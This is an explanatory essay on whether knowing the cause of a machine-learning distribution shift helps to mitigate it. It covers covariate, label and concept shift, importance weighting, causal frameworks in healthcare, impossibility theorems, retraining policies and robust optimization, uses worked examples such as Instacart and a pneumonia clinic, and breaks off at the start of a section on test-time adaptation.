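# Does knowing why a distribution shift happened help to mitigate it?

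## What a distribution shift is and how people respond to one

A machine-learning model learns patterns from past data and applies them to new cases. A distribution shift occurs when the new cases follow a different distribution from the past data, and it often makes the model's predictions worse. Researchers disagree about whether people responding to a shift should first find out why it happened.

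Instacart, an American grocery-delivery company, faced this decision in March 2020. It uses a model to predict whether an item will be on the shelf at a particular store, so that it can suggest a replacement if the item probably won't be. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reported that the accuracy figure the company used to judge the model fell from 93% to 61% as customers stockpiled toilet paper, hand sanitizer and staple foods. The engineers cut the training data from several weeks to at most ten days, refreshed the predictions every hour instead of every three, and retuned the model's settings. By June the figure was back to about 85%. Instacart later said it had also moved the cut-off probability above which it offers an item for sale, because a new cut-off works at once, while a model needs many observations to adapt.

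Everyone at Instacart knew about the pandemic, but that knowledge may not have helped much, since an engineer who had seen only the falling number might also have tried fresher data. Instacart describes floods in New York and shortages of baby formula as distinct crises with a common pattern, and wants scalable solutions that cover all of them. But knowing the cause would have mattered if the drop had come from a broken feed of shoppers' reports, because the ten days of fresh data would have been bad.

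### Kinds of shift

A model receives inputs X and predicts an outcome Y. The source is the distribution of X and Y in training, with density p(x, y), and the target is their distribution in use, with density q(x, y). A loss function ℓ(f(x), y) measures how bad the prediction f(x) is when the outcome is y, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (Kimura and Hino, 2024) defines a model's expected error as its average loss over a distribution. Training reduces the average loss on source data, but users care about the average loss on the target.

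Probability theory allows two ways of splitting the joint distribution:

P(X, Y) = P(X) P(Y|X) = P(Y) P(X|Y)

P(X) describes how often each input occurs, and P(Y|X) gives the chance of each outcome once the inputs are known. The other split starts from how often each outcome occurs and asks what inputs go with it. The common kinds of shift follow from these factors, and Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, give a medical example of each:

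- Covariate shift: P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. Doctors apply a model to older patients after training it on younger ones.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes while P(X|Y) stays the same. A disease is more common at the second hospital but produces the same symptoms there.
- Y|X shift: P(Y|X) changes. A revised treatment protocol alters what happens to patients with the same recorded features.

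The terminology is inconsistent. Kimura and Hino trace covariate shift to a 2000 paper by Shimodaira, and target shift, another name for label shift, to Zhang and colleagues in 2013. Label shift is also called prior probability shift and, in medicine, prevalence shift. Different authors call a Y|X shift concept shift, concept drift or outcome shift, and some reserve concept drift for cases in which P(X) stays fixed.

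The kinds of shift also overlap more than their definitions suggest. Suppose 80% of people with a disease cough and 10% of people without it do. If 10% of the population has the disease, 47% of people who cough have it. If only 1% of the population has it, the figure is 7%. P(X|Y), the probability of a cough given disease status, is the same in both populations, but P(Y|X), the probability of disease given a cough, is very different. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists P(Y|X) among the things that change under label shift.

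A real shift may not fit any one definition. Butler and colleagues think that in healthcare several factors usually change together. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) studies a combination, label shift followed by covariate shift or the reverse, partly because critics have found either kind alone too narrow for common tasks. It can also be impossible to tell covariate shift from label shift. An engineer without outcomes from the target sees only that P(X) has changed, and either kind of shift can change it. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish the two.

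### Faults in the data

Sometimes a distribution shifts because the records changed while the world stayed the same. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the true inputs X from the recorded inputs X*, which are produced by a chain of tables, joins and pipelines. In its running example, a music-streaming service uses a model to predict which subscribers will leave, partly from how active each one is. If people use the service less, recorded activity falls and more of them leave. If an identifier mismatch stops the software from linking some users to their listening events, the software fills in zeros. Recorded activity then falls in much the same way, but nobody is more likely to leave.

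The mismatch is a data fault. It doesn't change P(Y|X), but it does change P(Y|X*), where X* is the recorded version of X, because the group with zero recorded activity now contains many keen listeners. An analyst who had the outcomes but only the recorded columns would report a Y|X shift.

### Five questions about a shift

People who write about understanding a shift can mean quite different achievements by it. At least five questions are in play:

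1. Did the data change? A statistical test that compares a source sample with a target sample addresses this.
2. Where did they change? An answer picks out particular inputs or groups of cases.
3. In what way did they change? An answer gives the kind of shift, or describes how the values moved.
4. How much does the change harm the model? An answer compares expected loss before and after.
5. Why did they change? An answer names an event or mechanism in the world or in the data pipeline.

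Whether a shift happened, whether it does harm and why it happened are separate questions. In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) studied a model that predicts deaths in hospital, using the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. In February 2015, two of the hospitals upgraded their troponin test, a blood test for heart damage, to a more sensitive version. This would be expected to cause a shift, but the researchers found none. They did detect a shift at another hospital, where the number of BNP and D-dimer tests (blood tests for heart failure and for clotting) changed. That shift was harmful. Among patients with respiratory disease, the model's AUROC, the probability that it ranks a patient who dies above one who survives, fell by 0.12. Detecting the shift and measuring its harm does not explain why the number of tests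 changed.

The size of a change is a poor guide to how much harm it does. Leest and colleagues point out that a failed join can leave a whole group of columns empty with little effect on a model, while a short delay in updating a single input can harm it substantially.

A precise account of how the data moved can also leave the reason open. Kulinski and Inouye (2023), in *Towards Explaining Distribution Shifts*, define an explanation of a shift as a map T that carries source points approximately onto target points. The simplest such map moves every point by the difference between the two means:

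T(x) = x + (target mean − source mean)

Richer maps move different clusters of points by different amounts, which helps an operator who would otherwise have to compare averages column by column. Kulinski and Inouye also mention a company whose monthly sales have fallen, either because of a temporary supply problem or because customers' tastes have changed. But the same map could describe the fall in either case.

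The phrase "P(Y|X) changed" also describes a shift without explaining it, though it is easy to mistake for a cause. Suppose a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, from patients' vital signs. Among patients with a certain set of readings, 20 in 100 develop sepsis at the hospital that built the model and 10 in 100 at a second hospital. That is a Y|X shift. In Butler and colleagues' version of this example, the second hospital has different monitoring equipment, so the same patient produces different readings. The second hospital might instead use a newer definition of sepsis. The move from the Sepsis-2 to the Sepsis-3 criteria replaced markers of inflammation with markers of organ dysfunction, which changed who counts as a case. Or the second hospital's patients might differ in something that neither hospital records, such as treatment before admission. Each of these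 causes could produce the same two rates, but calibrating the monitors would help only if the monitors caused the shift. Some researchers conclude from examples like this that a response has to fit the cause.

### Responses

*From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 94 studies of model monitoring, describes an engineer who receives an alert that page visits by younger shoppers have dropped. If a marketing campaign for older shoppers has temporarily skewed the traffic, the engineer can wait. If a competitor's sale has changed how younger shoppers behave, the model needs retraining. If someone changed the format of a table and corrupted the input, the pipeline needs repair.

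Engineers and hospitals have more options than these. Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, discuss several of them for medical models, and the other works above supply the rest:

- Waiting leaves the model as it is until the disturbance passes or enough new data have accumulated to act on.
- Switching the model off keeps its predictions from users. The University of Michigan did this with the alerts of the Epic Sepsis Model in April 2020, after nurses reported too many of them, according to *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*.
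- Reverting puts an older model or a simpler fallback in its place.
- Moving a threshold, as Instacart did, changes which predictions lead to action and leaves the predictions alone.
- Recalibrating rescales the predicted probabilities so that they match the frequencies in the target.
- Retraining fits the model again on newer data. Fine-tuning is a lighter version that starts from the existing model; in Toronto the researchers adjusted only its last layer.
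- Reweighting fits the model again on the source data, but counts some examples more heavily than others.
- Repairing the data fixes a broken table, or remaps the inputs after a hospital revises its coding system.
- Collecting data adds new cases, new inputs or better labels. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, expect that clinics which grade the same image by different rules may have to annotate part of their data again.

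An engineer's options depend heavily on whether outcomes from the target are available. Ordinary recalibration and retraining need these outcomes, which often arrive late. A lender, for example, may learn of a default months after granting the loan. Importance weighting, the standard form of reweighting, can work without target outcomes, but only under strict conditions.

### Importance weighting

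For covariate shift, the method gives each source example with inputs x the weight

w(x) = q(x)/p(x)

where p and q are now the densities of the inputs alone in the source and the target. Suppose that half of the source patients are under 50, while in the target only 20% are. Younger patients get the weight 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 and older patients 0.8/0.5 = 1.6. If a model errs on 10% of the younger and 30% of the older patients, its error on the source is 20%. The weighted error is 0.5 × 0.4 × 10% + 0.5 × 1.6 × 30% = 26%, which is also its error on the target.

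The general argument is short. The weighted average loss over the source is

E_p[w(X) ℓ(f(X), Y)] = ∫∫ (q(x)/p(x)) ℓ(f(x), y) p(x) P(y|x) dx dy

The two p(x) terms cancel and leave ∫∫ ℓ(f(x), y) q(x) P(y|x) dx dy, which equals the average loss over the target if P(y|x) is the same in the source and target. The first condition is therefore that the shift is a covariate shift. The second is coverage, which means the source must have some inputs wherever the target does, since weighting can't make up for patients who never appear in the training data. An engineer must also estimate the ratio, usually from unlabelled source and target inputs, and Kimura and Hino warn that the estimates deteriorate badly when the two distributions are far apart.

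Under label shift the weight depends only on the outcome, w(y) = q(y)/p(y), as *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) notes. The outcome frequencies in the target may come from outside data, such as an epidemiological study. Black box shift estimation, one of the methods in Kimura and Hino's survey, gets the weights from the model's predictions. It counts how often the model predicts each class in the target, then uses the model's pattern of mistakes on source data to work out which class frequencies would produce those counts.

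Even where both conditions hold, weighting can make the fit unstable, because a few source examples with very large weights can dominate it. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, soften the weights by raising them to a power λ between 0 (no correction) and 1 (full correction), then average over models with different values of λ. They also show that the correction is unnecessary when a linear model has the right form, because the same coefficients are then best in the source and the target, and an ordinary unweighted fit converges to them. The weights matter when the model is too simple to fit the true relation everywhere, because they move its errors to regions that are rare in the target.

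The streaming example shows what happens when the first condition fails. Leest and colleagues used importance weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, without outcomes from the target. When they simulated a real fall in activity, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming that performance had not changed. When they simulated the failed join by setting activity to zero for a random half of the users, importance weighting was off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change. Importance weighting used genuinely inactive source users, who leave more often, as stand-ins for active users with missing records. An engineer could not have detected this difference from the calculation of the weights.

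## The case for finding the cause before acting

Researchers who want to diagnose a shift before acting tend to start their argument with the person who receives the alarm. Kulinski and Inouye observe that most earlier work stops at detection, on the assumption that a human operator will understand the shift and handle it well. They call understanding the shift "critical" if the operator is to decide efficiently what to do, if anything. In *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), practitioners detected shifts easily but struggled to tell technical failures from harmless changes, and they ended up asking analysts who knew about marketing campaigns or supply disruptions.

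Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, state the view most directly: "Different distribution shifts require different algorithmic and operational interventions." If only P(X) changes, one robust model may work well on both the source and the target, so it makes sense to look for one. If P(Y|X) changes, a model may have to do worse on the source to do well on the target, and the source data may contain little information about the new relation between X and Y. An engineer might then do better to collect target data or record a missing variable that accounts for the difference, such as patients' lifestyle or income. Liu and colleagues conclude that choosing an intervention requires understanding why the distribution changed. Most of their argument, though, requires knowing only the kind of shift and the groups of cases it affects, not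 its cause.

### A causal framework for healthcare

Butler and colleagues argue that knowing the kind of shift is not enough to choose a solution. In their fictional sepsis example, investigators try importance weighting before they notice that the monitors differ, and it barely helps. P(Y|X) can change because a causal mechanism changed, because an unrecorded common cause of X and Y became more or less frequent, or because a hospital selects its patients differently. They describe these causes as "each producing the same statistical signature but requiring different solutions".

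Their framework has four stages, and a team may go back to an earlier one at any point:

1. The team decides what to predict, from which inputs and in which hospitals or periods.
2. It draws a causal graph, with arrows from causes to effects. An extra node stands for the hospital or period, with arrows to whatever varies between them.
3. It checks feasibility: whether enough of the useful inputs are stable, and whether data, computing power and privacy rules allow the model to adapt after deployment.
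4. It chooses among the methods that remain, comparing candidates on data where possible.

One of Butler and colleagues' case studies concerns a model that predicts severe dementia within two years, partly from whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for the symptoms of Alzheimer's disease. A cautious clinic prescribes it only when symptoms are advanced, so a prescription there means that severe dementia is probably close. A model trained at that clinic would greatly overestimate the risk at one that prescribes the drug at the first signs. Butler and colleagues would leave the drug out and rely on a blood or spinal-fluid marker of the disease, unless the model's developers already have data from the new clinic and can adjust for its prescribing policy.

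A second case study concerns readmission for heart failure. A specialist hospital admits people who have severe heart failure, severe asthma or both. Patients without asthma must have had worse heart failure to get in, so asthma appears to protect against readmission. At a community hospital that admits more freely, the pattern weakens. Butler and colleagues propose weighting each training patient by 1/P(admitted | asthma, heart failure), which undoes the selection but requires data on people the hospital turned away. In both case studies, an analyst would see that an input no longer predicts the outcome as it used to, but couldn't tell from that alone whether to drop the input, as in the first case, or reweight the patients, as in the second.

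These case studies are reasoned examples, and Butler and colleagues did not test whether teams that draw causal graphs build better models than teams that don't. They also acknowledge that real causal graphs are often wrong or incomplete, that some shifts have undocumented origins, and that many strategies may work well when a shift is weak. Their framework is mainly for designing a model before anything has gone wrong. A team that knows about prescribing policies can predict their effect on the model, but it is harder for an engineer to work back from an unexplained fall in accuracy to its cause.

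### One change with three explanations

The main argument for finding the cause first is that target data without outcomes fit several causes, and each cause implies a different correct model. The data alone therefore can't determine how to fix the model.

A small example shows how this works. It adapts an illustration from *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018), in which coughing becomes a stronger sign of pneumonia during an outbreak. A clinic predicts pneumonia (Y = 1) from one input, whether the patient's record shows a cough (X = 1). In the source, 20% of patients have pneumonia. Of those with pneumonia 80% cough, and of those without it 20% do. Therefore

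P(X=1) = 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32

P(Y=1|X=1) = 0.16/0.32 = 0.50

Some months later, half of the records show a cough. The clinic doesn't yet know which of the new patients have pneumonia. At least three stories fit:

- An outbreak has made pneumonia more common, which is a label shift. If π is the new share of patients with pneumonia, then 0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.5, so π = 0.5. The risk for a patient with a cough is now 0.8 × 0.5/0.5 = 0.80.
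- A neighbouring clinic has started to send over its coughing patients, who are otherwise like the clinic's own. This is a covariate shift. More patients cough, but a cough means what it did before, so the risk stays at 0.50.
- A new form has a data fault and records a cough for 26.5% of the patients who have none. That adds 0.68 × 0.265 = 0.18 to the share of records with a cough. These extra patients have the risk of people who don't cough, which is 0.04/0.68 = 0.059. The risk given a recorded cough is (0.32 × 0.50 + 0.18 × 0.059)/0.50 = 0.34.

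| Per 1,000 patients | Outbreak | Referrals | Faulty form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Records with a cough | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Pneumonia cases among them | 400 | 250 | 171 |
| Risk given a recorded cough | 80% | 50% | 34% |
| Risk given no recorded cough | 20% | 6% | 6% |
| Errors if the model predicts pneumonia for every recorded cough | 20% | 28% | 36% |

Suppose the clinic starts treatment when the risk is above 60%. It should treat the 500 patients with a recorded cough if there is an outbreak, and nobody otherwise. If it assumes an outbreak when the form caused the shift, it treats 329 people who don't have pneumonia. If it keeps the old model during an outbreak, it leaves 400 people with pneumonia untreated. Collecting more records won't help the clinic tell the three explanations apart, since under all three, exactly half of the records show a cough.

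The clinic can't get around this by trying several repairs on the new records and keeping the most accurate, because it can't measure accuracy either. In the table, the same model errs on 20%, 28% or 36% of patients depending on what caused the shift. If the cause was an outbreak, the error rate is 20%, the same as in the source. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) proves more generally that labelled source data and unlabelled target data determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the target only if some assumption about the shift singles out one P(Y|X) for the target.

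Garg and colleagues nevertheless offer a method for estimating accuracy on the target data. If a model is 90% accurate on the source data, the method finds the confidence level that 90% of its source predictions exceed. The share of target predictions that exceed the same level is the estimate of target accuracy. On a range of image and language benchmarks, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods. Their own theorem implies that the method must fail on some shifts, so its success suggests that the shifts in those benchmarks have something in common. Using it on a new shift still means assuming that the new shift shares that feature.

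### The impossibility theorems

One might hope that a cleverer algorithm could find a repair that works whichever story is true. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, prove that in general none can. Domain adaptation is the task of learning to predict in the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data. They consider covariate shift and two other assumptions that might make it possible:

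- Similar inputs: the source and target inputs are so close in distribution that simple rules can hardly tell them apart.
- A shared good model: some single model of the chosen type has a low error on both the source and the target.

Earlier work had shown that similar inputs and a shared good model are together enough for successful adaptation. The 2010 theorems show that covariate shift plus only one of those assumptions is not enough. For any algorithm and sample size, there is a way to assign outcomes in the target that satisfies the assumptions but gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of getting at least half of the target cases wrong.

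The proof for covariate shift with similar inputs can be pictured with numbered points on a line, each a possible input. The source uses only the odd points and the target only the even ones, so the two distributions look almost identical at a coarse scale. Every odd point has the outcome 0. The even points might all have the outcome 0 or all have the outcome 1. Covariate shift allows both cases because no input occurs in both distributions. The algorithm receives the same data in either case, so it has to produce the same model. That model gets each even point right in one case and wrong in the other, so its two error rates add up to 100% and at least one of them is 50% or more.

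Assuming covariate shift gave an exact answer of 0.50 in the pneumonia example because the source had good coverage of every input. It contained plenty of records with and without a cough, so the clinic could look up the risk for each. But images and long medical records almost never repeat, so an engineer who assumes covariate shift for them must also assume something about how the outcomes of one input relate to those of another. Ben-David and colleagues note that giving the missing inputs a tiny probability in the source would satisfy the coverage condition without changing the phenomenon much, because a realistic sample would still contain hardly any of them.

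They also construct two tasks that look identical to the algorithm but on which importance weighting has opposite effects. In a version with round numbers, source inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and target inputs all lie between 0.9 and 1. The outcome is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. The model can only choose a cut-off, predicting 1 below it and 0 above it.

Without weighting, the best cut-off on the source is 0.7, since it misclassifies only the last tenth of the inputs. The model therefore predicts 0 for every target case. Importance weighting puts all the weight on the last tenth, and because the source outcomes there are 1, the model predicts 1 there instead. This reduces the error on the target from 100% to almost zero if P(Y|X) has stayed the same, but raises it from zero to almost 100% if the outcomes in that region have flipped. The engineer can't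 work out from the available data whether to apply weighting.

These are worst cases, and a flip that complete must be rare. The theorems rule out a general guarantee for any method that uses no target outcomes and makes no further assumption. They don't show that adaptation usually fails, and Ben-David and colleagues say that it works in practice.

### When matching the inputs does harm

Like importance weighting, a popular approach in deep learning tries to make the source resemble the target. It trains a neural network to turn the inputs into features whose distribution is the same in both, and then fits a classifier to the source features. The hope is that this classifier will also work on the target features because they look the same. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, show that the classifier may still fail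 on the target.

In one counterexample, source inputs lie between −1 and 0, and the upper half has the outcome 1. Target inputs lie between 1 and 2, and the lower half has the outcome 1. A model that predicts 1 for inputs between −0.5 and 1.5 and 0 for all others is right every time. Adding 1 to each source value and subtracting 1 from each target value matches the inputs perfectly, with both sets spread evenly between 0 and 1. But the outcome 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and the lower half in the target, so a model that is perfect on the matched source is wrong about every target case.

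Different outcome frequencies cause trouble even without this sort of reversal. Suppose that 20% of source patients and 50% of target patients have pneumonia, as in the outbreak. If the features have the same distribution in both, any classifier that uses them predicts pneumonia equally often in both. If it predicts pneumonia for 20% of patients, it must miss at least 30% of all the patients in the target. If it predicts pneumonia for 50%, it must raise false alarms for at least 30% of those in the source. Anything in between divides the damage, so the two error rates always add up to at least 30%. Zhao and colleagues prove a general bound of this type:

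source error + target error ≥ ½ (d_Y − d_Z)²

where d_Y measures how far apart the outcome frequencies are, d_Z measures how far apart the features are, and d_Y is at least as large as d_Z. (Both are Jensen–Shannon distances, which run from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.) Better matching makes d_Z smaller and the bound larger. When outcome frequencies differ, an engineer who succeeds at matching the features and at fitting the source is pushing errors into the target.

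Zhao and colleagues looked for this effect in three standard collections of handwritten and printed digits, in which the digits occur with different frequencies. They trained a network on one collection, the source, while matching its features to those of another, the target. In four such tasks, accuracy on the target rose quickly, in fewer than ten rounds of training, and then slowly declined while accuracy on the source kept improving. This fits the theory but is only suggestive, since the collections also differ in how the digits look. An engineer without target outcomes would have seen only the improvement on the source.

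Similar limits apply to training a robust model before any shift has occurred. Some methods require the model's features to be statistically independent of a nuisance attribute, such as the hospital an image came from, either overall or among cases with the same outcome. *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) proves that no single independence requirement is valid for every kind of shift. The right one depends on whether the attribute and the outcome are related through causation, a common cause or selection. In a small simulation with one dataset for each relation, neither of the two requirements compared gave the best accuracy on all three datasets.

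### How much one has to know

These results show that any response to a shift, including doing nothing, needs some assumption about how the source and the target are related, at least when no target outcomes are available. A clinic that leaves its pneumonia model alone assumes that the risk given a cough is still about 50%, which is true for the referrals but not for the outbreak.

Mitigating a shift doesn't necessarily require knowing its full cause. The pneumonia might come from a new strain, a cold winter or an outbreak in a nearby care home. As long as pneumonia produces coughs at the same rate as before, the risk is 80% in each case, and the clinic can calculate it without knowing which one occurred. The calculation requires a restriction on P(Y|X), and knowing the cause is only one way to get it. Butler and colleagues are right that knowing only the kind of shift can be too little,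 as the sepsis monitors show, but their example supports investigating further only when the extra detail would change the remedy.

It may not be possible to find the cause. If the data fit several causes, a diagnostic method needs information beyond those data to identify the right one. Castro and colleagues say that discerning causal structure generally requires background knowledge of how the data were collected. They suggest asking whether the annotation would have been different if someone had edited the image first. A radiologist's outline of a tumour would change, so the image causes the annotation, whereas a laboratory result from a biopsy would stay the same. In the pneumonia example, knowing that disease causes coughs makes a label shift a natural guess, but it doesn't rule out referrals or a faulty form.

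The example also makes the problem look harder than it is, because it has only one yes-or-no input. Suppose the records also include fever, which 70% of patients with pneumonia have and 10% of the others, and that fever and cough are independent within each of these groups. In the source, 22% of patients have a fever. An outbreak would raise this to 40%, the referrals would raise it to 27%, and a fault in the cough field would leave it at 22%. A clinic that was sure it faced one of these three could use the fever rate to tell which, without any outcome data.

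*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes a method with a similar logic. It estimates how common each disease is in the target and adjusts the comparison between source and target for this. If the difference disappears, the method attributes it to prevalence. If a difference remains, the images themselves must have changed. This works because the method considers only a change in prevalence, a change in the images, or both. With more candidate causes, the ambiguity returns, because some other change in P(Y|X) could produce the same records of cough and fever. Richer data reduce the number of explanations that fit, but someone still has to decide which explanations to consider.

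### Target outcomes as a way out

The obvious objection is that the clinic should just test patients for pneumonia. If it tests 100 patients with a recorded cough, its estimate of their risk will have a standard error of at most five percentage points, which is easily enough to tell 80% from 50% and usually enough to tell 50% from 34%. It could then use the measured risk without asking about outbreaks, referrals or forms. Even Liu and colleagues report that a small validation set from the target "goes a long way". For many problems, I think this objection defeats the strict view that one must always find the cause first.

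Outcomes can be expensive to collect, however, or arrive too late to help, and more demanding prediction tasks require more of them. Han, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, study classifiers that return a short list of plausible classes and must include the true one often enough for every class. They show that even unlimited unlabelled target inputs are not, in general, enough to determine how inclusive the lists should be. The number of labelled target cases needed per class grows in proportion to (log K)/ε², where K is the number of classes and ε is the tolerated error in the cut-offs. Halving the tolerated error therefore takes about four times as many labels, and rare classes require more labelling because an engineer must label many other cases to find them.

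Outcomes resolve only part of the ambiguity, because they show the new P(Y|X) but not what produced it. Suppose wildfire smoke gives a cough to 26.5% of the patients who would otherwise have none, whether or not they have pneumonia. The records and outcomes would then have the same joint distribution as under the faulty form, so the risk given a recorded cough would be 34% in both cases, and retraining would produce the same model.

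But the best response depends on the cause. If the clinic X-rays everyone whose risk is above 40%, it will X-ray nobody when it uses the retrained model. Repairing the form would restore the distinction between real and false coughs, and the clinic would then X-ray 320 patients in every 1,000 and find 160 of the 200 with pneumonia. No such repair exists for the smoke, because those patients really are coughing. *Root Cause Analysis of Measurement and Mechanistic Anomalies* (Suhr, Kaltenpoth and Vreeken, 2026) draws the same distinction for individual unusual records, noting that one can often safely correct a measurement error, while a change in the process that generated the record needs more careful thought.

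The cause also affects how long a repair will last. If the clinic retrains on the faulty records and someone later fixes the form, the correction will shift the data again, and the model will assign a 34% risk to patients whose real risk is 50%.

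## The case for acting without knowing the cause

A clinic that retrains its model on records from a faulty form ends up with a worse model than a clinic that repairs the form, but it can start at once, without an investigation. Engineers often make this trade by using reason-agnostic methods, which don't use a diagnosis of the cause. Researchers who develop these methods usually argue for a particular technique and don't claim that causes never matter. The title of *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) comes closest to a general claim, since it names a remedy (training a model further on its own predictions for the target data) without naming a kind of shift.

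### Retraining on recent data

If engineers have enough correctly labelled examples from the target, they can learn the new P(Y|X) directly, whatever changed it. They mainly have to decide how far back the training data should go. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, divide the error into two parts. Statistical error comes from having too few examples, so it shrinks as the training window grows. Drift error comes from including examples that follow an older distribution, so it tends to grow with the window. If the distribution changes by at most Δ from one example to the next, training on the latest r examples gives an error of roughly

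√(ν/r) + rΔ

where ν measures how flexible the models are. With ν = 1 and Δ = 0.0005, and ignoring constants, the best window is 100 examples, which gives 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. If the drift were a thousand times slower, the best window would be 10,000 examples and the error would be 0.015.

Engineers rarely know Δ. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm chooses a window without estimating it:

1. Start with a window of r = 1, the latest example.
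2. For every model under consideration, compare its average loss on the latest r examples with its average loss on the latest 2r, and note the largest difference.
3. If sampling noise could explain that difference, double the window and repeat.
4. Otherwise stop and train on the latest r examples, because the older ones come from a noticeably different distribution.

They prove that the resulting error is within a constant factor of the best bound available to someone who knew the drift in advance.

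Engineers may not even need to detect a shift before retraining. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) simulated streams of 10,000 examples in which P(Y|X) starts to change halfway through. The model stays frozen between retrainings, and engineers can retrain it only 5, 10 or 20 times. The table gives the average accuracy after the change for four retraining policies.

| When to retrain | Abrupt change | Gradual change | Recurring change |
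| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On a fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| When recent errors pass a threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| When a statistical test finds that errors have changed | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| Never | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

The schedule did best when the change was abrupt or gradual. The error threshold responded to random noise and used up about 70% of its retrainings before anything had changed, while the statistical test often missed gradual changes. When the relation switched back and forth every 1,000 examples, the threshold and the test did slightly better than the schedule, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. On real network traffic records, a frozen attack-detection model was right 84% of the time with scheduled retraining and 29% without retraining.

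These results are stronger evidence against waiting for an unreliable alarm than against the value of knowing about the shift. The schedule did about half of its retrainings before the change, so an engineer who knew when the change had happened should have been able to beat it. Alarms have also worked better in other studies. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (2025) found about the same accuracy for scheduled and alarm-triggered retraining, and *Prepared for the Unknown* (2025), a case study of forecasting computer capacity, found that alarms saved retraining time with little loss of accuracy. But when Dasari tested a linear model that learned a little from every new example, no policy beat never retraining by a meaningful margin, so the timing hardly mattered.

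Retraining relies on the recent labels being correct and the near future resembling the recent past. Suppose the clinic's software starts recording half of the positive pneumonia results as negative. The recorded risk for a patient with a cough falls from 50% to 25%, and a retrained model learns the lower figure. Testing it on other recent records won't expose the mistake, because they contain the same fault. More of these records would only bring the model's estimate closer to 25%. Mazzetto and Upfal's algorithm would eventually treat the fault as drift and discard the older, correct records.

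### Ensembles that replace their members

Retraining replaces the whole model at once. An adaptive ensemble combines many small models and replaces them one at a time as they get worse. In 2020, *Streaming Active Deep Forest for Evolving Data Stream Classification* (2020) counted ensembles as almost all of the strongest methods for data streams, in which labelled cases arrive continuously. A well-known example is the adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that works as follows:

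1. Each tree learns from every new labelled case, but counts it a random number of times (six on average), so that the trees differ from one another.
2. Detectors monitor each tree. If one of them gives a warning, the algorithm starts growing a new tree in the background.
3. If the warning develops into a confirmed drift, the new tree takes the old one's place.
4. The trees make each prediction by a weighted vote.

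The detectors respond to a change in a tree's performance, and the algorithm replaces the tree in the same way whatever caused the change. This works if outcomes arrive promptly and the new relation lasts long enough for new trees to learn it. Verma, Nowak-Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tabular Foundation Models On Data Streams*, tested the adaptive random forest on a simulated stream with abrupt changes. The second change came before the forest had regained even the lowest accuracy level they tracked. Faulty labels can also make a good tree look bad and lead the algorithm to replace it.

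### Preparing for the worst case

Distributionally robust optimization prepares a model before any shift has happened. Engineers choose a set 𝒬 of distributions that the model might meet, and then look for the model f whose expected loss is lowest under the worst of them:

min over f of [ max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ℓ(f(X), Y)] ]

*Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2018) describes this as importance weighting without a known target. In the group version, 𝒬 contains every mixture of some known groups, such as younger and older patients. A mixture's error is a weighted average of its groups' errors, so the worst mixture consists entirely of the group with the highest error. In practice, the training algorithm gives more weight to whichever groups currently have large errors.

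Suppose 80% of source patients are younger and 20% are older. Model A errs on 10% of the younger patients and 30% of the older ones, while model B errs on 18% and 20%. Plain training selects A because its average error on the source is 14%, against 18.4% for B. Robust optimization selects B because its error on its worst group is 20%, against 30% for A. B has the lower average error on target patients if more than 44% of them are older. An engineer can choose B without knowing whether a new care home or a change in referrals will bring in more older patients.

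The guarantee covers only the distributions in 𝒬. If a new treatment changes the outcomes of older patients, or a fault corrupts their records, the target isn't a mixture of the source groups and B's error could be far above 20%. The engineer could enlarge 𝒬 to include such cases, but *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) warns that very broad sets can produce overly pessimistic models, optimized for implausible distributions. *Out-of-distribution Robust Optimization* (2024) shows with examples of covariate shift and label shift that if the engineer ignores which kind of shift is possible, the set has to be very large to contain the target, and the solution becomes more conservative as the shift grows. Robust optimization doesn't require knowing the cause of a shift, but it benefits from a good idea of what could change.

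### Adapting without outcomes

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model while it is in use, with nothing but the unlabelled inputs it receives. The best-known method is Tent, which Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, designed for neural networks that standardise their internal features. It processes target inputs in batches:

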